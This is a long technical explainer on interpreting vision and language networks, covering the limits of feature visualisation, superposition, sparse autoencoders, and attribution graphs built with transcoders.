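In their 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that when people had photographs as references, their confident answers were more often right than their hesitant ones for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two of the seven networks.

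## Why a maximally activating image leaves most of a unit's behaviour open

Clearer pictures might have raised people's scores in those experiments, but even a perfect picture of a unit's strongest input doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs. Units with the same strongest input can respond very differently to the rest.

Suppose two units each take a single input *x*, a number from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation is *x* and the second's is *x*¹⁰. Both have their lowest activation, 0, at an input of 0, and their highest, 1, at an input of 1, so searching for the most and least activating inputs gives identical results for both. But at an input of 0.9, the first unit outputs 0.90 and the second outputs 0.35. The first unit's activation is above 0.5 for half of all inputs, and the second's for only about 7% of them.

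### What the theorems prove

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a set of theorems on this point. They treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image into an activation, with all pixel values and activations between 0 and 1. A visualisation consists of the least and most activating images and their activations:

Φ(*f*) = (*x*ₘᵢₙ, *x*ₘₐₓ, *f*ₘᵢₙ, *f*ₘₐₓ)

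This is a generous definition, since a real search may miss the true maximum, and many published pictures show only the strongly activating end.

A decoder is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation for every possible image. It could be a computer program or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation on any image.

A decoder that ignores the visualisation and always predicts the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any decoder, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range.

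The proof needs only two units for each visualisation. If the lowest activation is 0 at *x* = 0 and the highest is 1 at *x* = 1, they are

*g*(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and *h*(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*)

At *x* = 0.5, *g* is 0 and *h* is 1. The decoder receives the same visualisation for both, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The visualisation also doesn't determine whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

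The argument works almost as well without the flat stretches that make *g* and *h* reach their extremes at many inputs. The functions *x*¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ each have a single lowest and a single highest point, and at 0.5 they give about 0.001 and 0.999.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether it helps to know what kind of function the unit computes.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can the reader reliably predict its activation, even roughly? | Can the reader tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
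|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight-line pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
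| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Linear" here allows a bias. Some of the assumptions narrow the possibilities. A convex function can't rise above a straight line between two points on its graph. This rules out *h* and halves the error that the theorem guarantees. But *x* and *x*¹⁰ are both convex, so the reader still can't tell whether an input of 0.9 produces an output in the upper or lower half of the range. A limit on the rate of change helps if it is strict enough. With a maximum slope of 1, a unit that goes from 0 to 1 over this interval must be the *x* unit, but a maximum slope of 2 allows both *g* and *h*.

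Even linear units can be ambiguous if they have more than one input. These two have two pixels each:

| Pixels *x*₁, *x*₂ | Unit A: 0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1 | Unit B: 0.1*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ + 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (least activating) | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 (most activating) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The most activating image sets every pixel to 0 or 1, so it reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. This depends on how the search limits the image. If it limits the image's overall length, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, the best image for a linear unit is proportional to its weights. For the earlier unit with weights of 3 and 4, the best image (0.6, 0.8) and the extreme activations of 5 and −5 are enough to recover both weights and the bias of 0. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regulariser could make linear units predictable, but most units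 in deep networks are not linear.

### What the lack of a guarantee means

A "no" in the table means that for almost every unit of that kind, another unit of the same kind has the same visualisation but behaves very differently. Predictions can still be right most of the time. If 999 units in a network behave like *x* and one behaves like *x*¹⁰, someone who assumes that every unit behaves like *x* will nearly always be right, even though the visualisation does not guarantee it for any particular unit.

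The row for trained networks relies on a very broad definition of training. It covers any network that fits some dataset as well as possible, and the proof uses invented data. For *g*, the data consist of examples whose average answer at each input *x* is exactly *g*(*x*), and the data for *h* are constructed the same way. Real image networks learn from photographs, through a procedure that may favour some functions over others. The theorems also measure error on the worst possible image, which may be a pattern that no camera would record.

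Geirhos and colleagues discuss this limitation. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily produce. How often it does is an open problem, and they think solving it would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

The theorems are therefore compatible with the finding that people can predict some activations from visualisations at better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer who does well on some units must do badly on others that have the same visualisations. This is true over the whole class of functions, but a particular network may not contain those other units. Their stronger point is that the observer has no known way to tell in advance which kind of unit a picture represents.

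The theory also suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to understand. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units of InceptionV1 with human scores from the 2023 experiment. They started activation maximisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. A linear unit's gradient would not change at all. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and the straightness of the whole search path had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which is fair since only one of the two measures supported the prediction.

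### Activations below the maximum

This ambiguity matters in practice when a unit responds to different things below its maximum. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divided each unit's activation range into eight equal bands and plotted which classes of image fell into each. One unit's strongest activations came from images related to snow, but its weaker ones came from images related to dogs, which methods that explained only the top activations missed.

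Zhou and colleagues found a similar shift in a DINOv3 feature when they sampled images at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high levels, they always contained a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A picture made by maximising the activation would probably show the ball but not the court.

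These are individual examples chosen to illustrate the point. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a broader test, which masked the activations within a chosen range and measured how much the network's predictions changed. If the network relied only on the strongest activations, masking those should have had the largest effect, but masking lower ranges changed the predictions about as much. A lower range may contain many more activations, so this does not show that each weak activation matters as much as a strong one. Some low ranges also seemed unspecialised, because most units had the same labels there, such as "sky or blue".

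Dataset examples have the same weakness if they come only from the top of a unit's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues note that their proofs also cover such examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a network with a known bias that was revealed by examples from the middle of the range but not by the most activating ones. Unlike activation maximisation, a dataset search can easily supply mid-range examples, an advantage Olah and colleagues had already pointed out in *Feature Visualization*.

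Showing the least activating images also helps. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys by running 1.2 million photographs through a model that predicts the neurons' responses. It collected both the most and the least activating images, because earlier work had found that many such neurons have raised resting activity that particular features suppress. Some of these neurons respond in a graded, roughly linear way, so the two extremes are probably a better guide to the responses in between than they would be for a unit like *x*¹⁰.

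The best image may also be unlike any typical image that activates the unit. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the difference between the most probable single outcome and a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but in practice that sequence never occurs, and typical sequences contain about 600 heads. Activation maximisation with a regulariser likewise finds the single image with the best total score. When images have many thousands of pixels, that image can be an extreme case, unlike almost all the others that activate the unit.

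### How a network processes its own visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues also tested visualisations on an unaltered InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a picture made for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They chose class units in the last layer because it is clear what these should respond to.

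The test used ten random classes, with ten visualisations of each, made with Olah and colleagues' method. For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations caused by two images. This compares the order of the units from least to most active, and gives 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (*r*ᵥ − *r*_d) / (*r*ₛ − *r*_d)

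Here *r*ᵥ is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, *r*ₛ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and *r*_d is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.45, 0.60 and 0.40, for instance, the similarity would be 0.25. A similarity of 1 means that visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of another class do.

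The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. The researchers sampled the comparisons because they estimated that a full calculation over every class and layer would take about 1,800 years.

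A difference in the earliest layers is not very worrying, because a good picture of a cat could have unusual colours or textures. Geirhos and colleagues are more concerned about the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues described units that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Perhaps any unusual image would fail this test. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two photographic baselines with other collections of photographs, including one with no objects from the network's 1,000 classes. Photographs of the same kind still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. This shows that the network can process unfamiliar photographs consistently. But each comparison used two images from the same collection, so they were unusual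 in the same way. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats.

A visualisation also scores higher on this scale if it includes things that merely accompany the object. Photographs of cows are similar partly because they often share a grassy background. A picture of only the cow would therefore score lower, even though leaving out the grass is one of the main reasons to make the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which a unit responds only to grass but its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. That picture would pass the test and still mislead the reader, so they describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation. The example of the cow without grass suggests that the test may not be strictly necessary either, though missing backgrounds alone seem unlikely to explain a similarity near zero across so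 many layers.

The test covered one network and one method, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. In the closest later evidence, Görgün and colleagues used the same basic method to make class pictures for five networks, then had each network classify its own. The share assigned to the intended class was 21% for ResNet50, 16% for DenseNet121, 60% for ConvNeXt, and 25% and 17% for two large vision transformers. In a t-SNE plot of the next-to-last layer, real photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters, while the pictures of all five breeds fell at a single point away from them. These pictures were therefore unlike photographs even near the end of the network, where Geirhos and colleagues had found more similarity in InceptionV1.

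Pictures from VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' own method, landed in the middle of the correct clusters. This is expected, because VITAL makes pictures that match the activations of real photographs. For the same reason, a good score on the layer test would be weak evidence for VITAL.

### Exploring and confirming

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues describe the method as one building block among several, writing, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They also warn that a genuine example can mislead by showing only one side of what a unit responds to.

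The main argument for synthetic images is that they can isolate the cause of an activation, and neither the theorems nor the layer test rules this out. But the theorems do mean that a reader can't tell from the image alone whether it has isolated the cause, or whether the same feature also drives the unit's weaker activations.

Geirhos and colleagues likewise call visualisations useful, but recommend using them for exploration rather than confirmation, and always with other methods such as dataset examples. The conference slides for *Don't trust your eyes* describe exploration as generating hypotheses. The baseball patch from the activation atlas illustrates both stages. A picture suggested an experiment that few people would have thought of, and tests on photographs then confirmed the idea.

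Confirming what a visualisation suggests matters most when a network's builders have a reason to hide something. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to change its visualisations with little effect on its accuracy, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations.

Bladon and Bent recently used feature visualisation to explore a setting where much of the answer was already known. Besides the face area, they made pictures for six other visual areas in the model of brain activity. For four successive areas, the patterns grew larger and more organised, as neuroscientists would expect. For an area that responds to motion, all five runs produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the program could only make still images. This surprising result suggested that the model had learned to recognise signs of motion in a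 still picture. They would need to optimise video to find out whether the model distinguishes these signs from real movement.

The pictures were less informative for an area that responds to places and scenes. All five runs produced parallel lines, with nothing that clearly looked like a landscape or a building, and Bladon and Bent declined to interpret them further. This area's pictures were the most consistent across runs, but that did not make them easier to understand. A reader who did not already know what the area responds to would probably have concluded that it detects stripes.

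## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units respond to several unrelated things, which makes pictures of them harder to interpret. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied their diversity term to unit 55 in one of InceptionV1's later layers, and the resulting pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. Anyone who had seen only one of them could easily have taken the unit for a cat detector or a car detector.

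### Several facets or several features

A unit that responds to varied images may still represent a single idea. Another unit in the same article, for example, produced pictures of several kinds of ball. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the different forms of one idea facets. A "grocery store" unit has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park.

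"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" made a separate picture for each kind of image that activates a unit. It took about 1,300 training images of a class and recorded the activations each produced near the end of a network much like AlexNet. It then used t-SNE to arrange the images on a plane according to these activations, divided them into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Activation maximisation started from each of these averages. For "bell pepper", this gave separate pictures of a single red pepper, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

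Hidden units were harder to interpret. One picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated the unit most strongly also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". They could not tell whether the unit really mixed several features or whether their clusters were impure, and two other visualisation methods did not resolve the question. Their method could also miss variety, as when searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both ended with a yellow dog.

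Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that unit 55 is a clearer case. Its pictures contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share. They call such a unit polysemantic. The argument is convincing for cats and cars, but in general the label depends on whether anyone can think of a common idea. Someone who had not thought of "underwater" might have called the turtle unit polysemantic too.

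Polysemantic units are also a problem for node-and-edge diagrams. If two connected units each respond to five features, the single weight between them covers 25 pairs of features, so a reader cannot consider each pair separately.

### Units and other directions

Single units may be the wrong thing to picture. The activations of a layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in an "activation space", which is a plane if the layer has two units. Each unit is an axis of this space, and a weighted sum of units is a direction. If the two activations are 3 and 1, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The first unit is the direction (1, 0), with a value of 3. A program can find or synthesise images for any direction, as it does for a unit.

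In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. For each unit and each random direction, they displayed the held-out images with the highest values. The images for a unit had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, but so did the images for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

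The evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye. This is enough to show that random directions can look meaningful, but not how often they do. Similar images also tend to cause similar activations throughout a layer, so the images with the highest activations along almost any direction may look somewhat alike.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each convolutional channel, they found the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceeded, and marked the areas of each image above that level. They then compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept:

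score = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

Bau and colleagues added up the pixels over the whole dataset and counted a channel as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 160 and they share only 11, then together they cover 249 pixels and the score is 11/249, or about 0.044. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

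To test whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do, researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turned each channel into a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts detected by at least one channel fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and the other on objects, and found a large drop in both.

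Rotating the channels lowered the count of concepts they matched, probably because the activation function acts on each unit separately, so training tends to line features up with units. The count includes only concepts on the list, so a rotated channel could represent an unlabelled concept. But the same limit applied to the original channels, and it is hard to see why it would hide so many more concepts after a rotation.

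The two findings are compatible, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than units. Neither experiment rules out that some carefully chosen directions are easier to interpret than any unit.

### Storing three features in two units

*Zoom In* describes a network that seems to mix features it had already separated. One InceptionV1 unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units for other purposes. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

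A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, A, B and C. No three directions in a plane can all be at right angles, so the best that the layer can do is space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes these steps as *x* = *Wf* and *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*), where the columns of *W* are the directions and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The bias *b* is 0 here, and the two units can have negative activations.

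| Active features (strength 1) | Activations of the two units | A, B and C before removing negatives | A, B and C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 in the first two rows is interference, the effect of one feature on the value of another. When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the network removes it. When two are active, each loses half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

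The arrangement therefore suits rare features. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to 57% if each feature is active on half of all inputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to represent five features with two units. When the features are nearly always present, the network gives the two most important ones a unit each and drops the others. When each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, the network stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds 0.31 to each of its neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference, but would also reduce the active feature from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes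 the same trade-off more generally, noting that a network can suppress small interference but also shrinks the values it should keep when it does so.

Two random directions typically interfere less in a larger layer. In a layer of 768 units, their interference is typically only about 0.04, so the layer can hold many more than 768 directions that barely affect one another.

Superposition would explain polysemantic units, since the first unit in the example responds to all three features. But the two differ, as the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates. Two features stored along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each affect both units, but they do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. A polysemantic unit therefore does not prove that a layer stores more features than it has units. For large networks, superposition remains a hypothesis, though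 a well-supported one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions shared among many units, a researcher has to find those directions before picturing them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from one layer's recorded activations. The original network stays unchanged. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations, here with shorter subscripts:

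*h* = *f*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *h* + *b*_d

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σₖ |*h*ₖ|

1. The encoder multiplies the layer's activations *x* by the weights *W*ₑ, adds a bias, and usually replaces negative values with zero. The result, *h*, has one number for each learned feature, and normally has many more numbers than *x*.
2. The decoder gives each learned feature a direction in activation space, which is a column of *W*_d. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds them up, with a bias, to get the reconstruction *x̂*.
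3. The loss *L* adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ. Training adjusts both sets of weights and biases to reduce this total.

The penalty is necessary because many combinations of features can give the same reconstruction. For example, with the three directions above, feature A alone at strength 1 exactly reproduces the activations (1, 0). The combination of A at 2, B at 1 and C at 1 also reproduces them, because B and C together contribute (−1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.1 and the second a loss of 0.4, so training favours the first.

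The penalty also makes the feature activations slightly too small. If A has a strength of 0.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, which is less than the total of 0.1 at a strength of 1. One way to avoid this is to drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. The autoencoders in Colin and colleagues' human study worked this way. For most of the networks, the autoencoder had 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active at each position in the image.

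To visualise a learned feature, a program runs an image through the original network as far as the chosen layer and then through the encoder. Activation maximisation works as before, except that it maximises *h*ₖ instead of a unit's activation, and the gradient passes back through the encoder before the original network. Starting from noise can fail, because a feature at zero may give the search no gradient to follow. Finding dataset examples needs no gradient, because the program only ranks images by *h*ₖ.

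### Pictures of learned features

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooling layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that sorted images into ten classes. Starting from noise, activation maximisation for the feature most closely linked to golf balls produced circular shapes and then the dimpled texture of a golf ball. The result is clear, but the setting was easy because the layer comes just before the final classification and most classes had one dominant feature.

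*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) tries a harder case, a middle layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It presents pictures made for ordinary channels and for features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The picture for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Another channel gave butterfly shapes at one stage of image generation and noise at two others. The pictures for the autoencoder's features showed human figures, roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall, among other things.

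The synthetic picture for one feature showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The feature's dataset examples had no object or texture in common, only a composition along the same diagonal, which would have been hard to notice without the synthetic picture. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes an automatic score that rates a feature by how similar its activating images are according to another network. A feature for diagonals could get a low score because its images show different things.

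Other pictures were uninformative. The human-figure feature gave plain images at one of the three stages where it was most often active. Another feature first gave a muddy texture like a crowd, and the cables appeared only after the researchers strengthened the regularisation. The method also needed a suitable starting image, which the program made by amplifying the feature while the model generated a picture. Without one, the method produced only noise for both channels and learned features.

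The comparison favours learned features, but it is weaker than it appears because Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye, tuned the settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, and presented selected examples. The dataset examples for the channel with paws and fur were all animals, so the channel may detect animals in general, much as the turtle unit may detect underwater scenes. The activation level did not distinguish clear pictures from unclear ones. The picture for the paws-and-fur channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation.

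Human raters scored the clarity of Zhou and colleagues' diffusion-based pictures at an average of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, and MACO's at 1.92. Both methods pictured the same 100 learned features, so the method rather than the feature must have caused many of the poor MACO pictures. Replacing units with learned features therefore does not remove the problems of activation maximisation.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that dataset examples may fail for features that are not tied to one place in the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) doesn't use dataset examples. It adds a feature to the activations that a blank white image produces, then has a connected language model describe what the image shows. Because the image is blank, the description can't come from anything else in it, but it reflects the feature's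 effect on the language model, which may differ from what normally activates the feature.

### Features that change or go missing

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model does not always produce the same features. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six vision transformers, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as stable if its direction was less than 60 degrees from that of some feature in the second autoencoder (a cosine above 0.5). In a space of 768 dimensions, this is far closer than chance, but it still allows quite different directions. Even with this threshold, only about half the features were stable for CLIP and DINOv3, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Using only the stable features changed scores in the pointing task by at most 3.3 points out of 100, so unstable features were not generally harder for people to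 locate. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes how a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into several narrower ones in a larger one. A general feature can also stay off when a more specific one is on, because the sparsity penalty is higher when both are active. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate for poodles if there is a separate "poodle" feature. Its pictures would not reveal this gap, so it would look like a general dog detector.

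The features don't capture all of the variation in the activations. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced between 71% and 90% of it, depending on the network. The rest might be noise, or it might contain features that the network needs.

### Whether the network uses a feature

An autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, and its loss does not depend on what later layers do with them. It can therefore find a feature that looks clear when visualised but has little effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, a researcher has to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

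Flovik did this by reducing the final-layer weights from the units that contribute most to a feature's decoder direction. Suppressing the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes. Another feature responded to towers, and its strongest images included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise a church by its stained glass or steeple. The images alone would have suggested that the feature mattered for both.

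The test is not perfectly selective, because several features can share a unit and reducing the unit's weights weakens all of them. Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik takes this as a sign that the network had learned to use towers as evidence against a chain saw, but the increase could also come from weakening other features that share the same units.

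## Node-and-edge diagrams with features as nodes

Suppressing a feature shows whether it affects the network's output, but not which other features it works through. Researchers have returned to node-and-edge diagrams to trace these connections. Earlier diagrams of hidden layers were hard to read partly because nobody knew what the units responded to. Researchers can now use feature visualisation to label them.

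### Weights between labelled units

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues represent each unit by its feature visualisation and show the weights between units. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for position and one each for the input and output channels. Choosing one channel from each layer leaves a small grid of weights, which a program can display much like a Hinton diagram. For any output channel, they usually show one grid for each of the input channels with the largest weights.

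The car detector in InceptionV1, which responds to windows above wheels, shows why the grids matter. Suppose for simplicity that each grid has only two positions, one above the other. The weights from a window detector are +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and those from a wheel detector are −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom. A window above a wheel gives a net input of 2. A wheel above a window gives −2, which the activation function turns into 0. Each detector's weights average 0, so if the line between two channels showed only the average weight, both lines would disappear.

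Voss and colleagues also condense all the car detector's input weights into one display. At each position in the grid, the weights from all the input channels form a vector, and the program makes a feature visualisation for that vector. The pictures show window-like shapes at the top and wheel-like shapes at the bottom. If one position responds to several very different things, its picture cannot show them separately.

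Approximating the weights as combinations of a few patterns also reduces the number of grids. Two patterns, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, can largely describe six units that detect boundaries between these surfaces. But for a unit that detects such boundaries in either direction, one pattern may combine detectors for both directions, which makes the pattern harder to interpret.

All these diagrams depend on their labels. A picture of a wheel is a poor label for a unit that also responds to something else, or whose weaker activations have a different cause.

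### When expanded weights cancel

Voss and colleagues connect units several layers apart using expanded weights, which combine the weights along every route between two units and can be calculated as gradients. Expanded weights are especially useful for skipping InceptionV1's "bottleneck" layers, which compress many channels into a few. Units in these layers are often polysemantic, which makes them harder to label than units in the layers on either side.

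The expanded weight from an earlier texture unit to the unit that detects boundaries in either direction nearly cancels, but the gradient for a particular input still shows the effect. In the earlier example, a unit has weights of +1 to A and −1 to B, which both have weights of +1 to a later unit. On an image where other inputs keep A on and B off, a small increase in the early unit's activation reaches the later unit only through A, so its effect is +1. If B is on and A is off, the effect is −1. For such cases, Voss and colleagues suggest using gradients for particular examples, or sorting the gradients from many examples into a few typical cases.

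### Replacing a language model's units with features

Attribution graphs also show effects on one input at a time, but their nodes are learned features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe how they made these graphs for language models.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. The units in the feed-forward layers are often polysemantic, so researchers replace them with learned features.

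A sparse autoencoder would describe a layer's activations without showing how the layer calculated them. The researchers therefore use a transcoder, which learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

*a*ₗ = *f*(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

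*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ, for *k* from 1 to *l*

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, *E*ₗ contains the encoder weights, and *a*ₗ lists the feature activations. The function *f* outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. *D*ₖₗ contains the decoder weights from the features of layer *k* to the output of layer *l*, and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared error plus a penalty that keeps most features off.

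The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When features replaced the feed-forward units throughout a smaller, 18-layer model, the resulting network gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half the tests. To exclude easy cases, the tests used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

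This is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention shares and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps. The corrected version uses these recorded values.
2. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the original feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph.
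3. They calculate the direct effect of each node on every later one.

The corrected version has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The outputs would match even with a poor transcoder, because the error nodes correct its errors, so the match is not evidence that the features work as the original units do.

The edge from an active feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

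where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the total weight along all the direct routes to *t*, including those through attention. Suppose *s* has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to *t*, so the edge is 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and −1, and an error node contributes 0.5, the net input to *t* is 3. On another prompt, *s* may be off, which makes the edge 0. The weight can also change, because the attention shares differ between prompts.

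Besides features and errors, the graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt and for likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot explain what caused the errors.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers therefore estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and scale the weights of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled weights along each path and add the products.

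For example, suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from node X and 0.4 from node Y. Node Z supplies half of X's input and a quarter of Y's. Its influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a node can rank highly even if its positive and negative effects cancel, as in Garson's measure of importance.

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt, which asks for an acronym:

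| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, excluding errors.

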